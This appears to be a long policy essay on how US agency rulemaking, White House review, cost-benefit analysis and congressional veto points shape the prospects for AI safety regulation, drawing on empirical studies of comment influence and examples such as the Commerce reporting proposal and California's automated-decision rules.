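Businesses comment far more than anyone else. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied almost 1,700 comments submitted between 1994 and 2001 on some forty rules from four agencies. Business interests sent more than 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups sent 6 percent. Only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and their influence grew with their share of the comments. Few people had noticed most of these rules, so the result may not apply to a famous one. In a separate study of forty rules, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), Susan Webb Yackee found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention, while the president's attention made no such difference.

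The imbalance was even greater in the ninety EPA rules on toxic air pollution mentioned earlier in the discussion of ossification. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting the cruder kinds of capture, such as gifts and promises of industry jobs, so any imbalance would more likely come from the procedure than from the staff. They counted every contact the agency had logged.

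| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |

Industry commented on all ninety rules, and public interest groups on fewer than half. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83 percent weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. The logical outgrowth duty may explain part of that gap, since an agency is less likely to face a complaint of unfair surprise when it deletes a requirement than when it adds one.

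The imbalance in contacts is much better established than the harm it did. Wagner and colleagues usually could not tell who had asked for a change, so they assumed that industry was behind the changes that weakened a rule. Their student coders often disagreed on some categories, and the researchers had no reliable way to separate large changes from small ones. An agency that expects pressure might also propose a stricter rule than it wants and then weaken it. Some of the weakening was probably right, because a factory's engineers sometimes know that a requirement won't work.

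Newer studies use language models to match comments with the text of rules, which allows much larger samples. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on the rules of 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026. Agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. Of the comments matched to provisions that agencies added to final rules, 26 percent had supplied some of the wording, compared with about 11 percent for provisions that agencies modified. So comments do change rules, although an agency's answer to a comment doesn't prove that the comment had any influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 854 rules by a scholar named Love, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text.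 Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) broke 36 EPA rulemakings into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report, and checked what happened to each. The EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the others. But when they compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was too uncertain to establish an effect. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference, and most revisions were to obligations that no commenter seemed to have addressed.

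This is a useful warning against crediting commenters with every change that follows a comment period, because agencies also revise rules for their own reasons. But it probably overstates the point. More than half of EPA comments arrive only as attached files, a form that organisations favour, and Fan and Yao recovered just 1,634 of these. They may therefore have missed comments on some of the obligations that seemed to attract none.

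On balance, comments make a modest difference, and well-resourced groups benefit more from them. The largest inequality comes earlier, in who knows a rule is coming and has the resources to work on it.

### Does procedure protect the public or the status quo?

Lawyers have traditionally defended open procedure as a safeguard against capture. *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law* (Coglianese, 2002) summarised the theory that if anyone can see what an agency is doing and object, rival interests will check one another and no industry can quietly take control of it.

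Bagley thinks notice and comment often helps the groups it was supposed to restrain. Everyone has the same right to comment, but those groups have the most time, money and expertise to use it. Industry can send an agency thousands of technical pages, which the agency must work through and smaller groups lack the resources to answer. The agency is left with a lopsided record and a credible threat of a lawsuit from only one side, and it may decide that a weak rule is better than none. More procedure would give the same groups more opportunities to influence the rule.

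Bagley also argued that every added step makes the status quo harder to change, which helps whoever is content with it. He pointed out that Democrats had opposed the Republican bills to add steps to rulemaking because they expected the bills to restrain regulation. He asked why, if more procedure means less regulation, so few Democrats wanted to remove some of the existing procedure.

One defence of the procedure is that it also protects existing rules, as it did with the methane rule in Nielson's example and when the Trump administration tried to suspend the 2015 water rule. But few binding federal rules on frontier AI exist, so at present the procedure mostly preserves the absence of rules and this protection is of little use to AI safety.

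A better reply to Bagley is that open records expose private influence. The EPA recorded its informal contacts, so we know that industry had 84 per rule and public interest groups had fewer than one. Bagley relied on a similar count for the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Financial institutions and their representatives accounted for 93 percent of the contacts that agencies had before issuing that rule.

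Still, Wagner and colleagues published their count in 2011, up to seventeen years after the rules came out, when it was too late to influence the drafting. The EPA also had no legal duty to log contacts before proposing a rule, and another agency might not have done so. Letting people request records is not enough either. Companies file far more requests under the Freedom of Information Act than journalists do, often to learn about competitors. Bagley favourably cited a proposal that agencies publish information without waiting for a request. In rulemaking, agencies could post every meeting with an outside party within a few days, from the start of drafting. This would add almost no delay and would let rivals object while the rule could still be changed.

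His critique is therefore stronger against the duty to answer everything than against publicity. He did not claim that procedure has no benefits, and he admitted there is little good evidence on how most procedures balance speed against accountability.

### What AI developers know

An agency writing an AI rule depends more than most agencies on the companies it regulates for information. A frontier developer knows how it trained a model, what its unreleased models can do and what went wrong in internal tests. Outsiders can test a released model but can't see most of this information.

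For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on AI policy in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers take up. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named the capture of academic research, and nine named the management of information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others. These opinions describe how influence works but do not measure how much there is. Hardly any of this influence depends on the comment period, so even a perfect comment process would leave most of these channels open. Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding the field independently of industry, giving civil society better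 access to policymakers, and strengthening transparency rules and procedural safeguards.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure not only from AI companies but also from professions and industries that AI threatens, including law, teaching, media and health care. It adds that large technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. If that is right, a comment record dominated by opponents of AI could be as misleading as one dominated by developers.

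Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 substantial comments in 40 federal proceedings on AI, many of which were requests for information rather than proposed rules. They found that universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses did in comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. These findings do not fit the usual picture of industry overwhelming regulators with research. They concluded that AI companies probably do not gain an information advantage through comments alone, and noted that citing few sources is inconsistent with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

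The same result can be read less reassuringly, because a developer's advantage lies in unpublished facts, which a count of citations cannot measure. Commenting is also voluntary, so a company may describe only the test results that help its case, and the agency has no way to know. An agency that wants the missing facts needs a legal requirement that companies report them, because a longer comment period would still let companies leave them out.

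### Two AI rules

The Commerce Department tried to create such a duty in September 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter. The proposal covered companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and owners of very large computing clusters. Developers would have reported on their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of tests in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour. President Biden had required the reporting in an October 2023 executive order.

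The comment period lasted 30 days and closed on October 11. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, so the comments never affected a binding requirement.

The comment period took up only one of the nearly fifteen months between the two presidents' actions. The department took more than ten months to issue a proposal and had over three more after the comments closed. A final rule might not have lasted long under the new administration, but repealing it in the ordinary way would have required another round of notice and comment, while an unfinished proposal could be dropped without one.

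The California Privacy Protection Agency completed rules for businesses that use automated systems to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them, under a state procedure that resembles the federal one. After discussing drafts in public for about a year, the agency opened the formal process in November 2024 and took comments until February 2025. In May it published a narrower text and gave the public about three weeks to respond. Its board adopted the rules in July, and the state office that checks regulations approved them in September. They took effect in January 2026, although businesses had until January 2027 to comply with the requirements for automated decisions.

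The revision narrowed the rules. The earlier text included systems whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the final rules cover only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The agency also dropped provisions on behavioural advertising and removed references to artificial intelligence. Business groups had pressed for a narrower rule, while privacy and labour advocates objected to the narrowing. The direction of change matches what Wagner and colleagues found at the EPA.

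It is hard to say how much of this the comments achieved. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025, warning about the costs of the draft, and a letter from a governor may well count for more than several hundred from the public. The case does show that rulemaking can be fast. The agency went from formal notice to approved rules in ten months, with two full rounds of comment, and then gave businesses another fifteen months before the central duties applied.

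### Comments written and read by machines

Mass comments predate chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including more than 7.7 million that one college student had filed under invented names.

Such large numbers of comments have less effect than one might fear, because agencies don't decide by counting comments and must answer each argument only once, however many people send it. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found mass comments had little measurable influence. Comment campaigns are also an unreliable guide to public opinion. *Public Pressure*, a study of such campaigns, reports that most commenters supported draft policies under Obama and opposed them under Trump, in line with the partisan leanings of the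 groups that mobilised them.

Agencies have dealt with form letters by grouping identical or nearly identical texts, but a language model can express one argument in ten thousand different ways. More seriously, it can write long technical comments that each raise a slightly different point, and agencies must answer every significant point. That is the most burdensome duty courts impose on them, and a company that wanted delay could exploit it with generated comments. A ban on AI-written comments would be unenforceable. It would also be a poor remedy, because the same tools could help a small charity write the technical comment it could never afford before.

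Spangher and colleagues tested what models contribute when asked to comment on a proposed rule. Across 558 federal proceedings, only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched one made by a real commenter. One model, GPT-5 mini, opposed the proposal in about 5 percent of its points, compared with 30 percent for humans. It seldom argued from experience, and about 60 percent of its points were about procedure. The models also commented on nearly every provision, while people concentrated on the few that affected them. All the models were well behind the best available when the study appeared, and newer ones may do better. The experiment did not measure how many real comments people now write with AI. But if many commenters accept a model's first draft, agencies will receive more polite requests for clarification and fewer accounts of how a rule would affect someone.

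At least seven federal agencies also report using AI tools to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Spangher's team built a system that recovered 88 percent of the links between comments and official responses that an earlier researcher had identified in the 2017 internet proceeding, and human checkers agreed with 95 percent of a sample of its labels. One component did far worse at some agencies than at others, and almost failed at the FDA and the Energy Department, where it had very few examples to learn from. Fan and Yao also had mixed results. Their language model agreed closely with human readers about which obligation a comment addressed, but a simpler program that compared texts could not reliably distinguish an editorial change from a substantive one.

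It is therefore reasonable to have a machine sort comments by subject, provided that officials check samples from each agency and each kind of commenter, but not to have it decide which objections deserve a change in the rule. In the tests by Spangher and colleagues, most of the models agreed most often with government commenters and least often with labour unions. An agency that used such a model to summarise the public's views might get a summary that repeats its own position. Officials should at least read in full the comments that a model marks as unusual or unimportant, since a warning about an unfamiliar danger could easily seem to be both.

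### What needs calendar time

Commenting takes a minimum amount of time because people have to learn that a proposal exists, read it, consult their members or colleagues, and perhaps rerun the agency's analysis. A developer with a policy staff can do this in two weeks, while a union or a university laboratory may need two months. A shorter comment period therefore shuts out the least organised groups first. Agencies can also shorten the process deliberately. The political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies under pressure from interest groups propose complicated rules and design short rulemaking periods to escape that pressure.

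A comment period of 45 to 60 days seems about right for a major AI rule, and 30 days is defensible for a simple reporting duty whose outline has been public for months. The European Commission usually allows four weeks for comments on a draft delegated act and does not have to answer each significant point. It is faster mainly because it does less with the comments, which is a loss if they contain good evidence.

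Most of the remaining work is desk work that agencies could finish in weeks. They can publish data and contact logs on the day of the proposal. Software can group several thousand comments by issue in days, and staff can then write one answer per issue instead of one per commenter. Congress could help by stating that this satisfies the Act and by limiting the length of comments, as Wagner has proposed, so that nobody gains by sending ten thousand pages. If an agency wants to make a change it did not foresee, it can follow California's example and open a second comment round of two or three weeks on the new text alone.

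An agency could get from proposal to final text in about four months, not counting White House review, if it allowed 60 days for comments, a month to analyse them, three weeks for a second round and two weeks to finish. That is roughly half the average for the fastest agency in O'Connell's data. The agency would need enough staff who understand AI, which few agencies have, and this schedule would not shorten the months or years of work before the proposal. The Commerce Department lost most of its time before the proposal, and no law required it to spend that time hearing from the public.

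## Cost-benefit analysis and White House review

The four-month schedule leaves out White House review, which an important rule goes through twice, before the proposal and again before the final text. Each review can last 90 days, so two full reviews would lengthen the schedule from four months to ten. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, sets out the procedure. Later presidents have amended the order but kept it.

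### How a rule gets through OIRA

*Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025), written by OIRA's acting head, describes the steps for agencies new to the process. An agency sends OIRA a list of planned actions, and OIRA decides, often within ten business days, which are "significant" and need review. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm a sector, jobs, health or safety. It is also significant if it conflicts with another agency's plans, changes the budgetary effect of benefits or grants, or raises novel legal or policy issues. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, but President Trump restored the $100 million threshold in January 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Significant rule*.

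Almost any rule on frontier AI would raise novel issues, so OIRA could review it even if it cost very little. An agency could not avoid review by issuing the rule as guidance, because the order now covers significant guidance documents too.

A rule above the $100 million threshold needs a full regulatory impact analysis. The agency's economists describe the problem, predict what would happen without the rule, and estimate the costs and benefits of the rule and its main alternatives, in money where they can. The prediction is especially hard for AI, because economists would have to forecast what AI systems will be able to do over several years and how much testing developers would do voluntarily. Their forecast could easily be out of date before the agency finished the rule.

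OIRA circulates the complete draft to other agencies and to White House policy staff. It has 90 days to review the draft, with a possible 30-day extension, as Farber and O'Connell note. It may accept the draft, negotiate changes, or return it with a letter explaining what is wrong. The agency cannot publish until the review ends. OIRA can also send a "prompt letter" suggesting a problem for an agency to take up.

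### What the review is for

The review is supposed to stop rules that cost more than they save. Staff who spend their careers on one danger may give too little weight to the cost of removing it. Review also helps agencies coordinate. If the Commerce and Energy Departments each planned to make AI developers report the same tests in different formats, OIRA would be well placed to notice. Finally, review makes rulemaking politically accountable, since voters can remove a president but not the civil servants who draft rules.

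Livermore and Revesz (2013), in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction*, doubted the first and last of these justifications. They argued that agencies can regulate too little as well as too much, and that a check on new rules corrects only the second error. They also doubted that review makes agencies more accountable to the president, because OIRA's career staff often supervise the president's own appointees at the agencies.

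They thought protection against regulatory capture was a better justification for White House review. An industry that deals with one agency for decades gains a lot from cultivating it. OIRA handles every subject, so a relationship with it is worth less to any single industry. Other agencies also comment on the draft rule, and cost-benefit analysis forces officials to consider people who never lobbied.

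But this protection has a large gap, because OIRA hardly ever reviews an agency's failure to act. If a company persuades an agency not to write a rule, OIRA has nothing to review. Livermore and Revesz proposed that OIRA also examine petitions for rules that agencies have rejected or left unanswered. Safety researchers could then petition an agency to require reporting of AI accidents and, if the agency ignored them, ask OIRA to find out why.

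Their argument may be weaker for AI than for most industries. A few AI developers matter so much to the economy and national security that they can speak directly to the president's advisers, and a generalist review office offers little protection against that influence.

### Whether analysis and review improve rules

A good impact analysis takes time to produce. In *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, Carrigan, Ellig and Xie tested whether having a good one helps a rule survive in court. They studied 126 economically significant rules whose proposals OIRA had reviewed between 2008 and 2013. Trained readers had scored each analysis from 0 to 20, and the average was 10.7. Courts later struck down at least part of 23 of the rules.

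When the agency had explained how it used the analysis in its decisions, each extra point for quality was associated with a 3.7-percentage-point lower chance of defeat. Quality made no clear difference for the other rules. An agency with a very poor analysis was better off not explaining how it had used it.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the main regression uses 25 variables to explain only 23 defeats, though the results were similar without the control variables. Agencies that analyse carefully may also be better at drafting rules and defending them in court, which would make the analysis look more beneficial than it is. Still, the finding makes sense, because judges have little reason to examine an analysis that the agency did not rely on.

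Extra time alone seems to have helped much less. Rules that took longer to go from the proposal's arrival at OIRA to final publication did not do clearly better in court. Rules with a deadline set by Congress did somewhat better than the rest, perhaps because Congress had also given those agencies a more specific task.

Winning in court does not prove that the analysis improved the rule. Agencies explained how they had used it for only 53 of the 126 rules, and Carrigan and colleagues cite earlier scholars who concluded that such analyses seldom influence decisions. Some agencies write the analysis after they have decided, to defend the decision. But the method does not always favour weaker rules. In a review of appeals court cases about agencies' economic analysis, also cited by Carrigan and colleagues, 56 percent of the decisions that struck something down suggested that the agency had regulated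 too little.

Formal White House review adds less delay than is often assumed. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between review and how long a rule took. Legal Planet similarly estimates that review takes up about 6 percent of the total time. But some reviews run past the 120-day limit. A report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, recommended that OIRA explain those delays publicly, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*. The official review time also excludes any bargaining before the agency submits its draft. Clark advised agencies to coordinate early if they wanted a review shorter than 90 days.

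### Agencies choose their moment

Agencies also control their own pace. Potter analysed more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus and reported in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* that rules moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more inclined to disagree with the agency writing them. The rules' complexity did not explain this. She concluded that agencies hurry to lock in a rule while the political climate is favourable, and otherwise wait in the hope that it will improve.

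Politics also affects when the White House releases rules. A Cato Institute review of Potter's later book describes a delayed rule whose timing the White House called coincidental, but seven administration officials said in interviews that politics had played a part.

Potter's finding complicates the usual remedy for slow review, which is a shorter deadline for OIRA. An agency that expects a hostile review can delay submitting its draft, and OIRA's deadline does not apply before submission. A statutory deadline for issuing the rule is harder to avoid, although agencies have often missed such deadlines.

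### Presidential control after 2025

For decades, some agencies did not have to send their rules to OIRA. They included the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Congress had made these agencies independent by putting each under several commissioners whom the president could remove only for cause, such as neglect of duty. In February 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14215 brought them under OIRA review, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. That May, OIRA completed its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*.

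The Supreme Court then removed most of this remaining independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, it held that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) predicts that the reasoning will apply to most commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue in federal court. On the same day, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from at-will removal because of the Fed's distinct history. The dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

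Congress therefore probably cannot stop the president from dismissing the members of an AI safety commission. This power makes it clear to voters whom to blame, and it lets a president who takes the danger seriously make the commission act quickly. But it also lets a president who doesn't take the danger seriously stop the commission's work just as easily.

It also makes the rules less predictable. Jamison (2026), in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, argued that independence makes a government's promises to investors more believable, much as Nielson argued slow procedure does. Jamison suggested that Congress could replace some of the lost independence with more specific statutes and limits on changing rules. Congress could also require a supermajority of commissioners to approve any action, according to the Congressional Research Service, which warns that this may leave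 an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. For AI safety, more specific statutes look like the better choice, at least for duties that will not soon go out of date.

The current White House uses its control mainly to reduce regulation. Another order requires agencies to accompany each new regulatory change with ten deregulatory ones (Klawans, 2026, *The 7 biggest deregulation actions Trump has taken*). *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), from OMB, the budget office that houses OIRA, applies the order to significant final rules and guidance documents that impose any cost above zero, however large their benefits. A new AI office would find this particularly difficult because it would have no old rules of its own to repeal.

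OIRA also reviews deregulation faster. An October 2025 memorandum set a limit of 28 days for deregulatory actions and 14 days for repealing rules the administration considers plainly unlawful, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*. The memorandum cited ossification as the reason for the change, according to Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation*. If 28 days are enough to judge the repeal of a safety rule, they should often be enough to judge its adoption, because repealing a useful rule can do as much harm as issuing a useless one.

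### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Cost-benefit analysis works best on frequent harms. An agency that wants to require a better car brake can count crashes, estimate how many the brake would prevent and compare the result with the brake's price. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how many a rule would prevent.

In an invented example, a safety rule costs $100 million a year and slightly lowers the yearly chance of an AI disaster that would kill one million people. The analysis values each life saved at $13 million, close to what federal agencies have used in recent years. Such values come from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

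The yearly benefit is the cut in probability × the number of deaths × the value per life.

| Illustration: cut in the yearly chance of disaster | Expected lives saved per year | Benefit per year | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $1.3 billion | +$1.2 billion |
| 1 in 130,000 | About 8 | About $100 million | About zero |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | $13 million | −$87 million |

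The rule's benefits far exceed its costs in the first row and fall short of them in the last. The rows differ only in the probability of disaster, which nobody can measure. More careful work on the other inputs would not settle whether the rule is worthwhile. For example, economists argue about the discount rate, which reduces the value of future benefits. Agencies now use 3 and 7 percent, while the 2023 version of OMB's instructions, since withdrawn, had a default of 2 percent, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. For a disaster ten years away, moving from 7 to 2 percent raises the benefit by about 60 percent, whereas the probabilities in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 100.

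Executive Order 12866 recognises that some benefits are hard to quantify and requires a "reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs, so an agency doesn't have to invent a probability. It can instead use break-even analysis, which calculates how large the benefit must be to equal the cost. Here the rule would have to cut the yearly chance of a disaster by $100 million ÷ (1 million × $13 million), or about 1 in 130,000. If officials think the rule would prevent a tenth of such disasters, it is worth having as long as the yearly chance of one is above 1 in 13,000. That judgment is much easier to make and defend than an exact estimate, and people who disagree a good deal about AI may still reach the same answer, unless some of their estimates are above 1 in 13,000 and others below.

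The break-even point also depends on the rule's cost. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who opposes current regulation of existential risk from AI because it would obstruct progress that brings "extraordinary benefits". If the rule in the illustration also delayed medical advances worth $2 billion a year, it would have to cut the yearly risk by about 1 in 6,000. An honest analysis has to include such losses, though they are nearly as speculative as the disaster.

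*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* defends precaution instead. It draws on Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and former head of OIRA, who accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. Regulators would then look for the cheapest way to achieve that margin, without having to show that the benefits exceed the costs. This approach helps them choose between two safety rules, but it helps less in deciding how much safety to require, because people can imagine a catastrophe to justify almost any expense.

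Other researchers hope to improve the estimates. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, work through written scenarios of AI catastrophes, and suggests that they might get better at estimating some quantities with practice. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm and proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much risk each component of a system may contribute. Both approaches would make assumptions easier to see and criticise. But practice improves forecasts mainly when forecasters find out whether they were right, which rarely happens with catastrophes.

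Another option is to exempt some rules from the analysis. The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* announced a proposal in October 2026 to do this for tax and benefit rules, on the grounds that the method slows and distorts them. An exemption for catastrophic AI risk would save time but also excuse agencies from asking whether a cheaper rule would work as well. A short break-even analysis would still require agencies to ask that question, and it takes far less work than a full estimate.

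It also makes sense to demand less proof for cheaper rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that restrictions on deploying a model need careful cost-benefit analysis, while a duty to register large models with the government has almost no downside. At $1 million a year, a registration rule in the illustration would break even if it cut the risk by only 1 in 13 million. This overstates the case for registration a little, because a register reduces risk only if someone acts on the information in it, and under OIRA's guidance agencies should count the cost of those later actions too. But the reports would also give officials better evidence about how likely the harm is, and an agency could commit in advance to updating its analysis as they arrive.

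## Coalition building and veto points in legislatures

Congress has not yet told any agency to supervise frontier developers, so most AI safety rules need a statute before an agency can analyse them or publish them for comment. To pass one, supporters must win over committees in both chambers, a majority of the House, usually 60 senators, and the president. A group strong enough to win at one stage can easily lose at the next, as the framers of the Constitution intended.

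### Why one majority is not enough

James Madison defended a two-chamber Congress in *The Federalist*, essays published in 1787 and 1788 in support of the new Constitution. In No. 51 he wrote that the legislature naturally dominates a republican government. His remedy was to divide it and give the two chambers different methods of election and as little connection as possible. In No. 62 he explained that a corrupt scheme would then need the agreement of both chambers, and that the less alike they were, the harder it would be for one group to control both. He admitted the check would sometimes do harm as well as good.

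Madison also valued delay. He wrote in No. 63 that people moved by passion, or misled by "interested men", sometimes demand measures they will later regret, and that a senate could hold out until they had thought again. He disliked frequent changes in the law too, because he thought they favoured the few with the money and time to follow them and discouraged merchants from investing in anything new.

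James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock restated the problem in economic terms in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which decisions will come up. If a small share of the group can decide, this person will often lose from decisions that others make. Requiring more people to agree reduces those losses, to zero when everyone must consent. But agreement also becomes harder to reach, and near unanimity each holdout can demand a payment for giving in. The best rule minimises the sum of these losses and the effort and payments needed to reach agreement. That rule need not be a simple majority, and Buchanan and Tullock favoured larger majorities for decisions that could seriously harm people.

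The term "decision costs" mainly referred to the time and effort of bargaining. For a fast-moving danger, it should also include the harm done while the bargaining goes on. Douglas Rae, in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), considered someone who minds equally when a law he opposes passes and when a law he supports fails. If he cannot predict which side he will be on, simple majority rule gives him the best chance of getting his way. A rule requiring a larger majority suits people who worry more about laws they oppose passing than about laws they support failing.

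In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis examined when policy can change. A veto player is a person or body that must agree to a change, such as whoever controls a veto point. Change is harder when there are more veto players with different views, when their views are further apart, and when those that are groups are more united internally. An extra player whose views lie between those of the others makes no difference, because it will accept whatever they all accept. In an earlier comparison of western European countries, Tsebelis found that governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer significant labour laws.

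Suppose, for example, that the strictness of AI policy runs from 0 to 10, that current law is at 1, and that each player accepts any change that brings the law closer to what they want. The House wants 5, the sixtieth senator wants 4 and the president wants 2. The president will accept nothing stricter than 3, because 3 is as far from 2 as current law is, so every possible deal lies between 1 and 3. An election that moves the House to 8 would leave this range unchanged, but an accident that moves the president to 4 would extend it to 7.

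### Veto points as a filter

Veto points can also improve the quality of laws if the people who control them can tell good bills from bad ones even slightly better than chance. Suppose a legislature has three independent veto points, and each lets through 80 percent of good bills and 50 percent of bad ones. A good bill survives all three with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, and a bad bill with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. If half of the bills introduced are good, about 80 percent of the resulting laws will be good, but nearly half of the good bills will be lost.

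The next table is based on 100 good and 100 bad bills. The last three columns give the total value of the laws that pass if a good law does as much good as a bad law does harm, if bad laws do three times as much harm, and if good laws do three times as much good.

| Veto points | Good bills passed | Bad bills passed | Value, equal stakes | Value, bad laws count triple | Value, good laws count triple |
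|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 1 | 80 | 50 | +30 | −70 | +190 |
| 2 | 64 | 25 | +39 | −11 | +167 |
| 3 | 51 | 12.5 | +39 | +14 | +141 |
| 5 | 33 | 3 | +30 | +23 | +95 |

When a good law does as much good as a bad law does harm, two or three veto points work about equally well. If bad laws do three times as much harm, five veto points are better than three, while having none is best if good laws do three times as much good. Someone who thinks that a missing AI law could lead to many deaths therefore has reason to want few veto points. But the same legislature will also vote on bills to weaken safety rules, and fewer veto points would help those pass too.

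The filter works much less well if the veto points are not independent, which is why Madison wanted the two chambers to be so different. If all three veto points always reach the same verdict because they rely on the same lobby for information and money, the second and third votes stop no additional bills, and half of the bad bills pass. An active lobby can make the results even worse. For example, if it cuts the chance of a good bill it dislikes to 40 percent at every stage and raises the chance of a bad bill it wants to 90 percent, only 6 percent of those good bills survive all three stages, compared with 73 percent of the bad ones.

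Lobbies also find it easier to block a bill than to pass one, because a bill has to get through every veto point and one friendly committee chair is enough to stop it. Veto points therefore give the public decent protection against laws written for one industry, but very little against an industry that wants to avoid regulation.

Veto points protect the status quo even when it is dangerous. A developer can train and release a far more capable model without winning a vote, but a rule governing that model needs to win several. As models improve, an unchanged law permits more and more dangerous activities without any legislator voting to allow them.

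### Crises and hurried laws

A crisis can get a bill past every veto point within weeks. Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*) pointed to the Congress of 2021 and 2022, which followed the attack on the Capitol and the start of the COVID pandemic. That Congress passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades, all with votes from both parties. The gun law has the clearest connection to a crisis, since it passed about a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

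The laws Congress passes in a crisis depend heavily on the bills it has ready. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It became law in 1938, with a new requirement that companies show a drug is safe before selling it. The delay had left people exposed, but the long preparation meant Congress didn't have to write the whole law in a panic.

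Congress had less time to prepare the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, on corporate accounting. A month after the telecommunications company WorldCom disclosed a huge accounting fraud, Congress passed the act by 99 votes to 0 in the Senate and 423 to 3 in the House. Roberta Romano argued in *The Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that existing research gave little support to several of the act's main requirements, including its ban on accountants selling many other services to the companies they audit. *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), a review of more than 120 papers by Coates and Srinivasan, found that the act's costs had fallen over time, but that the research could not settle whether it had done more good than harm.

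These cases suggest that a crisis is a bad time to start drafting. They do not show that hurried laws are generally worse, because critics tend to pick the ones that went wrong.

The evidence on how long laws last is better. Berry, Burden and Howell, in *After Enactment* (2010), followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. A programme was more likely to end or lose funding when the parties' strength in Congress had changed since its creation. A law with support from both parties should be less exposed to such changes, although the study measured the make-up of Congress, not how broad a coalition supported each programme.

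Congress may still repeal a law that passed with broad support. In 1988 it expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover catastrophic medical costs. The vote was 328 to 72 in the House and 86 to 11 in the Senate. Many older people then learned that they would have to pay for the new benefits themselves, and Congress repealed most of the law the following year. Sarbanes–Oxley passed almost unanimously and much more hurriedly, yet it has survived nearly intact. Whether a law lasts probably depends at least as much on whether the people affected accept it as on the size of the vote.

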